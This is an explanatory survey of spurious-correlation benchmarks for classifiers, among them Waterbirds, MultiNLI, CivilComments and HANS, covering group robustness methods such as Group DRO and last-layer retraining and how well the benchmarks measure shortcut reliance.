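# Spurious-Correlation Benchmarks for Language Models

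## What did the image benchmarks show about shortcuts and the last layer?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for a comment, or "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. In those examples, the correct label is often correlated with a feature that does not determine it. This is called a *spurious correlation*. For example, waterbirds usually appear in front of water, and sentences that contradict an earlier sentence often contain the word "never". A network has taken a *shortcut* if its predictions depend on such a feature. The feature that does determine the label, such as the bird's body or the meaning of the two sentences, is the *core feature*.

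Three benchmarks measure shortcuts in language models. In MultiNLI, negation words are spuriously linked to contradiction, and in CivilComments, mentions of social groups are spuriously linked to toxicity. HANS tests whether a model mistakes word overlap between two sentences for agreement in meaning. Much of the thinking about where shortcuts sit in a network comes from work on images, where an experimenter can paste a bird from one scene into another. The best-known claim from that work is that the problem is mostly in the network's last layer, and that replacing that layer fixes most of it.

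### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard image benchmark, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto pictures of ocean or lake, or of bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds got a water background and 95% of the landbirds got a land background. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give the training counts:

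| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) correctly but get every image in the two small groups wrong. Because average accuracy hides this failure, researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that even the rare combinations have enough images for a usable score.

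Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the network weights θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction for input x moves away from the label y. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the terms in that average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way, starting with a version of this common 50-layer image network that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network fit every Waterbirds training image and scored 97.3% on average at test time, but only 60.0% on the worst group. They saw the same pattern on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task there is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's gender.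 Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

### Training the whole network for the worst group

The remedy that Sagawa and colleagues studied, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average with a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

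where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training proceeds, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. It needs a group label for every training image.

Changing the objective was not enough. On CelebA, Group DRO with ordinary settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training. On Waterbirds it reached 76.9%. A large network can push the loss on every training example close to zero, which makes the average loss and the highest group loss nearly equal, so the two objectives barely differ. The network has then fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning much that carries over to new ones.

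Group DRO started to work well once the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large weights to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Standard training under the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that cannot fit every example fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. Adding a term of C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, puts more emphasis on small groups during training and raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

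### Core features that the network learns and underuses

These results could mean that standard training gives the network poor internal features, so the whole network needs retraining. Testing this requires splitting the network in two. The *encoder* is everything up to the vector that enters the final linear layer; in a ResNet-50 this vector holds 2,048 numbers. The *head* is that final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers as the score for each class. A shortcut could arise because the encoder never computes the core feature, or because the head gives it too little weight.

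In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued for the second explanation. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation, then tested each network on full images and on the same birds against plain grey. (The paper swaps the two bird classes when it lists the four group sizes; the table above corrects this.)

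| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, full images | Worst-group accuracy, background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background agrees with bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background agrees with bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on the 95% set scored 73.8% on full images and 93.7% with the background removed, within two points of a network trained only on images without backgrounds. Even the network trained with no counterexamples recognised birds on grey about as well. So these networks could tell the birds apart, but a conflicting background overrode that ability. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same effect when they reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy at 95% correlation was then 77.4% on full images and 93.1%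 with the bird removed.

All these networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned bird features before training on Waterbirds. The *Dominoes* experiments avoid this problem by starting from random weights. Each Dominoes image has two halves. The top half is the spurious feature and shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are very easy to tell apart. The bottom half determines the label and comes in three versions: a handwritten 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a photograph of a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). The top half agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

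Blacking out the top half is a poor test here because a black rectangle looks more like a 1 than a 0 and may bias the prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues used a *probe* instead. They froze the encoder and trained a small linear classifier on its vectors, using data where all four combinations of top and bottom were equally common. If the probe succeeds, the core feature is *decodable*, meaning that a linear layer can read it from the vectors, whether or not the original head used it.

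At 95% and 99% correlation, the probe came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, for all three versions. At 100%, the trained networks scored 0% on their worst group because they relied entirely on the digit. The probe still got high accuracy on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, but fell well short on MNIST-CIFAR.

A control experiment makes the results at 100% correlation less impressive. The researchers trained networks on the top halves only, so the encoder could not learn anything about the bottom, and then fitted a new head on the two-part images. The new head scored 92.5% when the bottom half was a digit, 92.1% when it was a piece of clothing and 61.4% when it was a vehicle. With clothing and vehicles, the probe on the fully trained network did about as well as this control. For coats and dresses, the high score may only mean that features for telling 0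 from 1 also happen to separate clothes. For cars and trucks, the encoder had learned little of use, since guessing gives 50%. MNIST-MNIST is the only version where the encoder clearly learned the core feature despite a perfectly correlated shortcut, with the probe scoring 99% against 92.5% for the control. When the correlation was below 100%, the probe beat the control in every version.

### Replacing the head

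If the encoder already supplies the core feature, a better head should be enough. The procedure that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this idea is *deep feature reweighting*, or DFR:

1. Train the whole network by standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Throw away the head and freeze the encoder. Run held-out images, which the encoder has not trained on, through it and store the resulting vectors.
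3. Balance the held-out data. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw an equally large random sample from each of the others. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, which leaves 532 in all.
4. Standardise each coordinate of the vectors to mean zero and standard deviation one.
5. Fit a new linear head by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and so drives many of them to exactly zero. To choose the strength of the penalty, fit on half of the validation data and compare worst-group accuracy on the other half; then refit on all of it.
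6. Repeat the fit ten times with different random balanced samples, and average the weights.

A small example shows how this can correct an error while the encoder stays as it was. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers. The first, z_bird, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird; the second, z_bg, is +1 for water and −1 for land. The head computes

$$s = w_{\text{bird}}\,z_{\text{bird}} + w_{\text{bg}}\,z_{\text{bg}}$$

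and answers "waterbird" when s is positive. Fix w_bird at 1 and ask which w_bg standard training would prefer. If background and bird agree in 95% of the images, the average logistic loss is

$$0.95\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(1+w_{\text{bg}})}\right)+0.05\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(1-w_{\text{bg}})}\right)$$

which is smallest at a w_bg of about 2.2. A waterbird on land has the vector (+1, −1), so its score is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, and the head calls it a landbird. Now balance the groups. Both coefficients become 0.5, the expression takes the same value for w_bg and −w_bg, and its minimum moves to w_bg = 0. The same vector (+1, −1) now scores +1, which is correct. Only one weight in the head has changed.

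Fixing w_bird is a simplification. If it were free to change, it would keep growing, because the bird coordinate in this example is never wrong, and it would eventually outweigh the background. Real encoders give a noisier bird signal. The additive form is fairly realistic, however. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

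In the same example, a new head could not help if the encoder passed on only the single number z_bird + 2.2 z_bg. Waterbirds would have the values 3.2 and −1.2 and landbirds −3.2 and 1.2, so no threshold would separate the two classes.

### How much a new head recovered

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with standard training and with the published results of Group DRO, using a ResNet-50 throughout:

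| | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

(The gains were smaller on the paper's two text benchmarks.) DFR lowers average accuracy by about four points on each dataset, as expected, because the retrained last layer no longer benefits from a cue that is usually right. The comparison with Group DRO is not quite even, because the two methods use the data differently. Group DRO uses group labels on the whole training set and uses the validation set only to choose settings. DFR needs group labels only on the validation set, but it fits weights to that set.

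Worst-group accuracy depended on how the last layer was retrained. Without the L1 penalty, it was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. The penalty helps on Waterbirds because the balanced set has about four times as many feature coordinates as examples. Retraining on balanced data from the training set instead of held-out data gave 90.2% and 80.7%. Sampling the groups equally often from the full held-out set, which repeats the few rare images many times, gave only 67.7% on CelebA. Retraining on training data balanced by class but not by group gave 74.5% and 52.9%, close to the results of standard training.

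Kirichenko and colleagues also trained encoders on data without the small groups, and used those groups only to fit the new head. With the new head, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. On these two datasets, the encoder evidently did not need counterexamples to learn the core feature.

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether Group DRO produces a better encoder than standard training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.9% with standard training and 90.7% with Group DRO and early stopping. After DFR retrained the head of each network, the scores were 91.1% and 89.9%. On CelebA, standard training scored 44.0% and Group DRO 90.6% before DFR, and 89.4% and 91.1% after it. Nearly all of Group DRO's advantage disappeared, which suggests that its training had mainly been finding a better head.

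### What pretraining supplied

An encoder can do well on Waterbirds without being trained on it, so these results don't establish that training on Waterbirds taught the encoder about birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new head to a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, without training the encoder on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Fine-tuning the encoder on Waterbirds before fitting the head raised it to 92.9%. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and the researchers advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

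The opposite experiment supports the same conclusion. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the encoder on Waterbirds from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is too few for the encoder to learn what a bird looks like.

CelebA is better evidence for the original claim. On this dataset, a network with no pretraining reached 85.0% after DFR, while ImageNet features without fine-tuning gave 73.1%, so most of what the new head used can come from the biased training data itself. The source of the features matters for language models because they are also extensively pretrained, and a new head that works may be using features learned in pretraining.

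### Does the new head still use the cue?

High worst-group accuracy does not prove that the shortcut is gone. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the gain on Waterbirds, from 72.9% to 92.6%, and then tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group. Among lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant ones but fell from 94.3% to 77.7% on benign ones.

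Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image each coordinate of the encoder's vector responded to. Some coordinates responded to the patch or the image border, and the new head gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and the new head gave some of these substantial weights. They concluded that DFR remains susceptible to the spurious feature. They leave open whether the logistic regression picks the wrong coordinates or the encoder has mixed the two features so thoroughly that they can't be separated.

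The mixed coordinates are a warning, but they do not measure how much the predictions depend on the patch, because a linear head can cancel a cue across coordinates. For example, if one coordinate encodes lesion plus patch and another encodes lesion minus patch, their sum contains no patch. The accuracies do not show a simple leftover shortcut either. If a patch still counted towards "benign", malignant lesions with a patch should be harder to classify than those without, but after DFR they were easier (98.6% accuracy against 85.8%). The head may have picked up some trace of the pasting, since every malignant image with a patch was artificial. Le and colleagues caution that the result may not extend beyond the skin images and that the activation maps may be inaccurate.

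A more direct test is to change the cue and see how the predictions change. Kirichenko and colleagues placed objects from a nine-class version of ImageNet on backgrounds from other images. A last layer fitted to ordinary images predicted the background's class instead of the object's in 14.8% of cases, and one fitted to images with shuffled backgrounds still did so in 11.2%. The limit of refitting only the last layer was clearer with texture. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images with their natural texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

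## What shortcuts do MultiNLI and CivilComments contain, and how strong are they?

The correlations in MultiNLI and CivilComments came from the people who wrote the sentences and comments, and researchers sorted the data into groups afterwards. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the makers chose how often a waterbird would appear in front of water.

### How negation became a sign of contradiction

MultiNLI is a dataset for *natural language inference* (NLI). Each example has two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman, who published the dataset in 2018, took the premises from existing English speech and writing. Crowdworkers then wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that had to be true, one that had to be false and one that might be either.

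A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, an older dataset built in the same way as MultiNLI. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradiction reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, which is to help support her family. To test how well such habits predict the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypotheses alone. It could not compare the hypothesis with the premise, yet it still predicted the labels well. Poliak and colleagues also proposed a hypothesis-only test of this kind in 2018.

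Different writers leave different word cues in a dataset. *IndoNLI* (2021) describes an Indonesian dataset with hypotheses written by lay workers and experts. In the lay part, the three words most strongly associated with contradiction are all negations, while in the expert part only one of the top three is.

Phrases other than negations can also predict the label. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. The MultiNLI benchmark tracks only negation, so a good score on it is not evidence that a model avoids other such cues.

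### The six groups of MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues turned MultiNLI into a benchmark for shortcuts. They count a pair as containing negation if the hypothesis includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", a list they took from Gururangan and colleagues. They divide the pairs into six groups by label (three options) and whether negation is present. Because the official test set is accessible only through online leaderboards, which do not give accuracy by group, they pooled the public data, shuffled it and assigned 50% to training, 20% to validation and 30% to testing. The counts and examples below come from Kirichenko and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues.

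| Label | Negation word | Training pairs | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No | 57,498 | he was up quickly | he sat the entire time and didn't move |
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 | within this conflict of values is a clash about art | there is no clash about art |
| Entailment | No | 67,376 | there was something like amusement in the old man's voice | the old man showed amusement |
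| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 | then it dawned on him that of course the lawyer did not know | he realised that the lawyer had no idea |
| Neutral | No | 66,630 | disneyland is huge and can be very crowded in summer | going to disneyland is every child's dream |
| Neutral | Yes | 1,992 | that's not too bad | it's better than nothing |

Of the 14,671 MultiNLI training pairs with a negation word, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the 191,504 pairs without one. The three labels are about equally common, so both percentages would be near 33% if negation were unrelated to the label.

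### The groups of CivilComments

The comment-hosting platform Civil Comments released its 1.8 million comments for research when it closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), at least ten annotators then rated the toxicity of each comment, and some comments had more than 100 annotators. A comment's score is the share of annotators who called it toxic. For about 450,000 comments, annotators also recorded which genders, religions, races and other identities the comment mentions.

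Most researchers use the version of CivilComments from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions. *WILDS* labels toxicity and identity mentions by majority vote. The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The labels depend on the comment's text, regardless of who wrote it.

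Some toxic comments attack a group of people and therefore name it, which makes identity terms more frequent among toxic comments. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless comments that mention the same groups. Borkan and colleagues published the underlying annotated dataset in 2019. With all eight identities merged into one cue, the training set looks like this:

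| Label | Identity mentioned | Training comments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | No | 148,186 | "Infrared rays cannot penetrate tinfoil." |
| Non-toxic | Yes | 90,337 | "I think you may have misunderstood what 'straw men' are." |
| Toxic | No | 12,731 | "Hahahaha putting his faith in Snopes. Pathetic." |
| Toxic | Yes | 17,784 | "That sounds like something a white person would say." |

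Among comments that mention an identity 16.4% are toxic, against 7.9% of the rest. Only 11% of all comments are toxic.

### How the correlations compare with Waterbirds

The 95% of Waterbirds is the share of each kind of bird that appears on its usual background. It is not comparable with the 76% of MultiNLI, which is the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word. The group counts allow a like-for-like comparison:

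| | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and label | water, waterbird | negation word, contradiction | identity mention, toxic |
| Examples with the cue | 26% | 7% | 40% |
| Cue present, among examples with the label | 95% | 16% | 58% |
| Cue present, among all other examples | 5% | 2.6% | 38% |
| Label, among examples with the cue | 85% | 76% | 16.4% |
| Label, among examples without the cue | 1.6% | 30% | 7.9% |

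How much a cue c should shift a guess about a label y follows from Bayes' rule, written in odds:

$$\frac{P(y\mid c)}{P(\text{not }y\mid c)}=\frac{P(c\mid y)}{P(c\mid \text{not }y)}\times\frac{P(y)}{P(\text{not }y)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures the strength of the cue separately from how common the label is. It is 19 for water in Waterbirds, 6.4 for negation words in MultiNLI and 1.5 for identity mentions in CivilComments. A negation word thus raises the odds of contradiction from about 1:2 to about 3:1. But 93% of MultiNLI pairs have no negation word, and the absence of one is weak evidence about the label. In Waterbirds, the absence of water is nearly as informative as its presence, because it means the background is land.

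The shortcuts in MultiNLI and CivilComments are weaker than the one in Waterbirds for a classifier that sees only the cue. In Waterbirds, such a classifier gets 95% of the training images right, compared with 77% for always answering "landbird". In MultiNLI, the best rule is to answer "contradiction" when there is a negation word and "entailment" otherwise, which is right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer. In CivilComments, the merged cue doesn't improve accuracy. Even comments that mention an identity are mostly harmless, so the best rule is always to answer "non-toxic", which is right 89% of the time. An identity mention can still matter alongside other evidence, by changing the prediction for a borderline comment.

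### Two ways of scoring CivilComments

Koh and colleagues score CivilComments on 16 groups, one for each combination of an identity and a label. They split each identity by label because two identities could have the same overall accuracy while the errors for one are false alarms and the errors for the other are missed abuse. The groups overlap, since a comment that mentions Black women counts under both "Black" and "female". Comments that mention no identity, about 60% of the training set, belong to no group and affect only the average accuracy.

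Izmailov and colleagues use a coarse version instead, with the four groups in the table of training comments above. Pooling the identities can hide low accuracy on one of them. One model trained in the standard way had an accuracy of 57.4% on toxic comments that mention Christians, but about 66% on average across all eight identities, weighted by their numbers of toxic test comments.

Scores on the four coarse groups therefore tend to be higher and are not comparable with scores on the 16 groups. Standard training scored 55.6% on the worst of 16 groups in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments and 61.0% on the worst of four in Izmailov and colleagues', though their training settings also differed. Group DRO, which trains the whole network for the worst group, has published scores of 69.9% with 16 groups and 80.4% with four.

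Some papers mix the two by training on four groups and scoring on all 16. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Just Train Twice* because Group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups. They defined their four training groups by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses toxicity and the mention of Black people only, as Koh and colleagues had done in some experiments. The choice of training groups seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues found a difference of 0.3 points in worst-group accuracy between the two groupings, and Koh and colleagues got similar results even with 512 training groups, one for every combination of label and identities. To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know how many groups the researchers tested on.

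### Which groups do worst

Liu and colleagues report accuracy for every group after standard training. They started from BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and trained it further on each dataset. On MultiNLI the average accuracy was 82.4%, and the groups came out as follows:

| | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 77.0% | 94.5% |
| Entailment | 86.1% | 80.4% |
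| Neutral | 81.8% | 67.9% |

The model is more accurate on contradictions when they contain a negation word and less accurate on entailments and neutral pairs when they do, as one would expect if it treats negation as a sign of contradiction. Accuracy is lowest on neutral pairs with a negation word, even though entailments with one are rarer in training, so rarity alone does not determine which group has the lowest accuracy. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, also report that this neutral group is usually the worst for standard models. Accuracy is second lowest on contradictions without a negation word, which make up more than a quarter of the data.

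The shortcuts in CivilComments are less clear-cut. The next table compares Liu and colleagues' results after standard training with those of Koh and colleagues, who gave toxic and non-toxic comments comparable influence during training. Koh and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so small differences mean little. The shares of toxic comments are calculated from the group sizes in the test set.

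| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Standard: non-toxic | Standard: toxic | Balanced: non-toxic | Balanced: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 96.3% | 57.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 14% | 94.7% | 64.7% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 15% | 93.4% | 62.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23% | 89.4% | 62.1% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 82.2% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
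| White | 28% | 84.7% | 68.6% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

(The two identical figures for Black after standard training may be a misprint in the paper.)

The benchmark is meant to catch models that flag harmless comments because they mention a demographic group, but after standard training, models do worst on toxic comments, which they often fail to flag. In Liu and colleagues' results, accuracy is lowest on toxic comments that mention Christians. Koh and colleagues' standard model also scored 57.4%, on toxic comments that mention other religions, while its average accuracy was 92.2%. The rarity of toxic comments can explain much of this failure without an identity shortcut, because it makes a model trained on average loss lean towards "non-toxic".

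The differences between rows suggest an identity shortcut. Comments that mention Christians are toxic slightly less often than comments in general, and the model correctly classifies nearly all the harmless ones but misses many of the toxic ones. Comments that mention Black people are toxic most often, and the model wrongly flags about a quarter of the harmless ones. For the groups in between, accuracy on harmless comments falls almost steadily as the toxic share rises. With the two labels balanced, the model's accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black or White people is among the lowest of any group, close to its accuracy on toxic comments about religion.

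Such a pattern would also arise if comments about race were harder to judge, a possibility that Koh and colleagues raise and could not rule out. To check, one could train a model only on comments that mention one identity and see how accurate it can get, but the groups are too small for that. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

### Errors in the group labels and the toxicity labels

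The four negation words are a rough stand-in for negation. In "it's better than nothing" the word "nothing" belongs to a set phrase and denies nothing in the premise. Such pairs are fair tests of whether a model reacts to the bare word, but some of the errors in the small groups may come from idioms being hard. (Whether a model should ignore negation altogether is another matter, since negation often does change the right answer.)

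The omissions are more serious because the list lacks "not" and its contractions, so "he sat the entire time and didn't move" falls into the group without negation words. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the top signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the SNLI hypotheses. If the same holds in MultiNLI, the shortcut also helps the model classify some contradictions in the group without negation words, and the 17-point gap between the two contradiction groups understates how much the model relies on negation. Liu and colleagues mistakenly illustrate the negation group with a "neither … nor" sentence that contains none of the four words on the list.

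In CivilComments, people decided which identities each comment mentions, but the example about "straw men" still counts as a mention of men. The toxicity labels are also noisy, because a majority vote turns a divided opinion into a yes or a no. Suppose 40% of all annotators would call a comment toxic. A random panel of ten would still include six or more of them about 17% of the time, and the comment would then be labeled toxic. If annotators disagree more about comments that mention some groups than others, even a model with no shortcut would score worse on those groups. Koh and colleagues say this may explain part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. They also caution that the score weights false alarms and missed toxic comments equally, which a moderation service might not.

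### Do the benchmarks rank methods consistently?

A benchmark for shortcuts should help researchers to tell which remedies work. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the published results of 22 training methods and found that benchmarks often disagree. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method, ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, a set of object photographs. They propose three requirements:

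1. *ERM failure*: a model trained in the standard way should do much worse on some groups than on others. Bell and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. The measure is the standard deviation across methods.
3. *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

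The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, which they express as

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here X_worst and Y_worst are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a model trained in the standard way, and M_RW is the same model trained with extra weight on small groups. K is large if the extra weight makes the correct labels much more probable, and near zero if it barely changes their probability. For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues checked whether its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows. A steeper fall means the benchmark has higher convergent validity.

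| | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI meets the first two requirements and fails the third. They criticize its use as a shortcut benchmark, which its makers did not intend. Their results for CivilComments are close to those for the image benchmarks. But they left CivilComments out when they used the most similar benchmark to recommend methods, because it had no suitable match. They explain that K depends on the model, so values from BERT and from an image network are not comparable, and MultiNLI was the only other BERT benchmark.

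That objection applies to their verdict on MultiNLI too. Its convergent validity of −0.04 comes largely from comparing a K from BERT with Ks from image networks. The low K itself is more informative. It suggests that the negation shortcut, as defined by the four words, accounts for little of the difficulty of MultiNLI's worst group, which is consistent with the cue occurring in only 7% of the pairs. But the word list may partly explain the low K. When Bell and colleagues deliberately corrupted the group labels of an image benchmark, K became worse at detecting a correlation that was still there. MultiNLI's group labels already contain errors, because the list omits "not" and every hypothesis with no other negation is therefore put in the wrong group.

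## What does HANS test, and how do trained models fare on it?

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models trained on MultiNLI treat word overlap as sufficient proof of entailment. A hypothesis that reuses the words of its premise is usually true, but not always. A program generates the HANS sentences, so every pair contains this overlap. HANS therefore avoids two problems with the MultiNLI groups, which rely on a word list that misses "not" and on whatever sentences crowdworkers happened to write.

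### Three heuristics that usually work

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn three rules of thumb, or heuristics:

| Heuristic | A premise entails | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
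| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The heuristics are nested, because a clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise.

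Training on MultiNLI favors these heuristics because they usually give the right label when they apply. In the training set, 2,158 pairs with full overlap are entailments and only 261 are not. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for subsequences, and 1,004 and 58 for constituents. Full overlap multiplies the odds of entailment by about 17. For comparison, negation words multiply the odds of their associated label by 6.4, and water backgrounds in Waterbirds do so by 19. But only about 0.6% of the 392,702 MultiNLI training pairs have full overlap.

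Many of the 261 exceptions are also poor evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a separate rule about missing negations and still rely on overlap everywhere else.

### How the test set is built

Each heuristic has ten templates, five for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed ones. One of the subsequence templates is "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", in which the first sentence does not entail the second. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 overall, half of them entailed.

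McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for describing something absurd, like a book reading a student. Where a construction depends on the verb, they used only verbs that occur in each relevant pattern at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set. They also excluded subsequences from the lexical overlap pairs and constituents from the subsequence pairs, so the three sets do not overlap.

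The group splits of MultiNLI and CivilComments divide a dataset's own examples, so even the smallest group also occurs in the training data. HANS is a separate test set containing constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. A model can therefore fail on HANS because it relies on a shortcut or because it has seen too few examples of these constructions.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral is often unclear in its pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. Models trained on MultiNLI still choose among three labels, so "contradiction" and "neutral" both count as non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the non-entailed half, or 50% overall, so the score on non-entailed pairs is the informative one.

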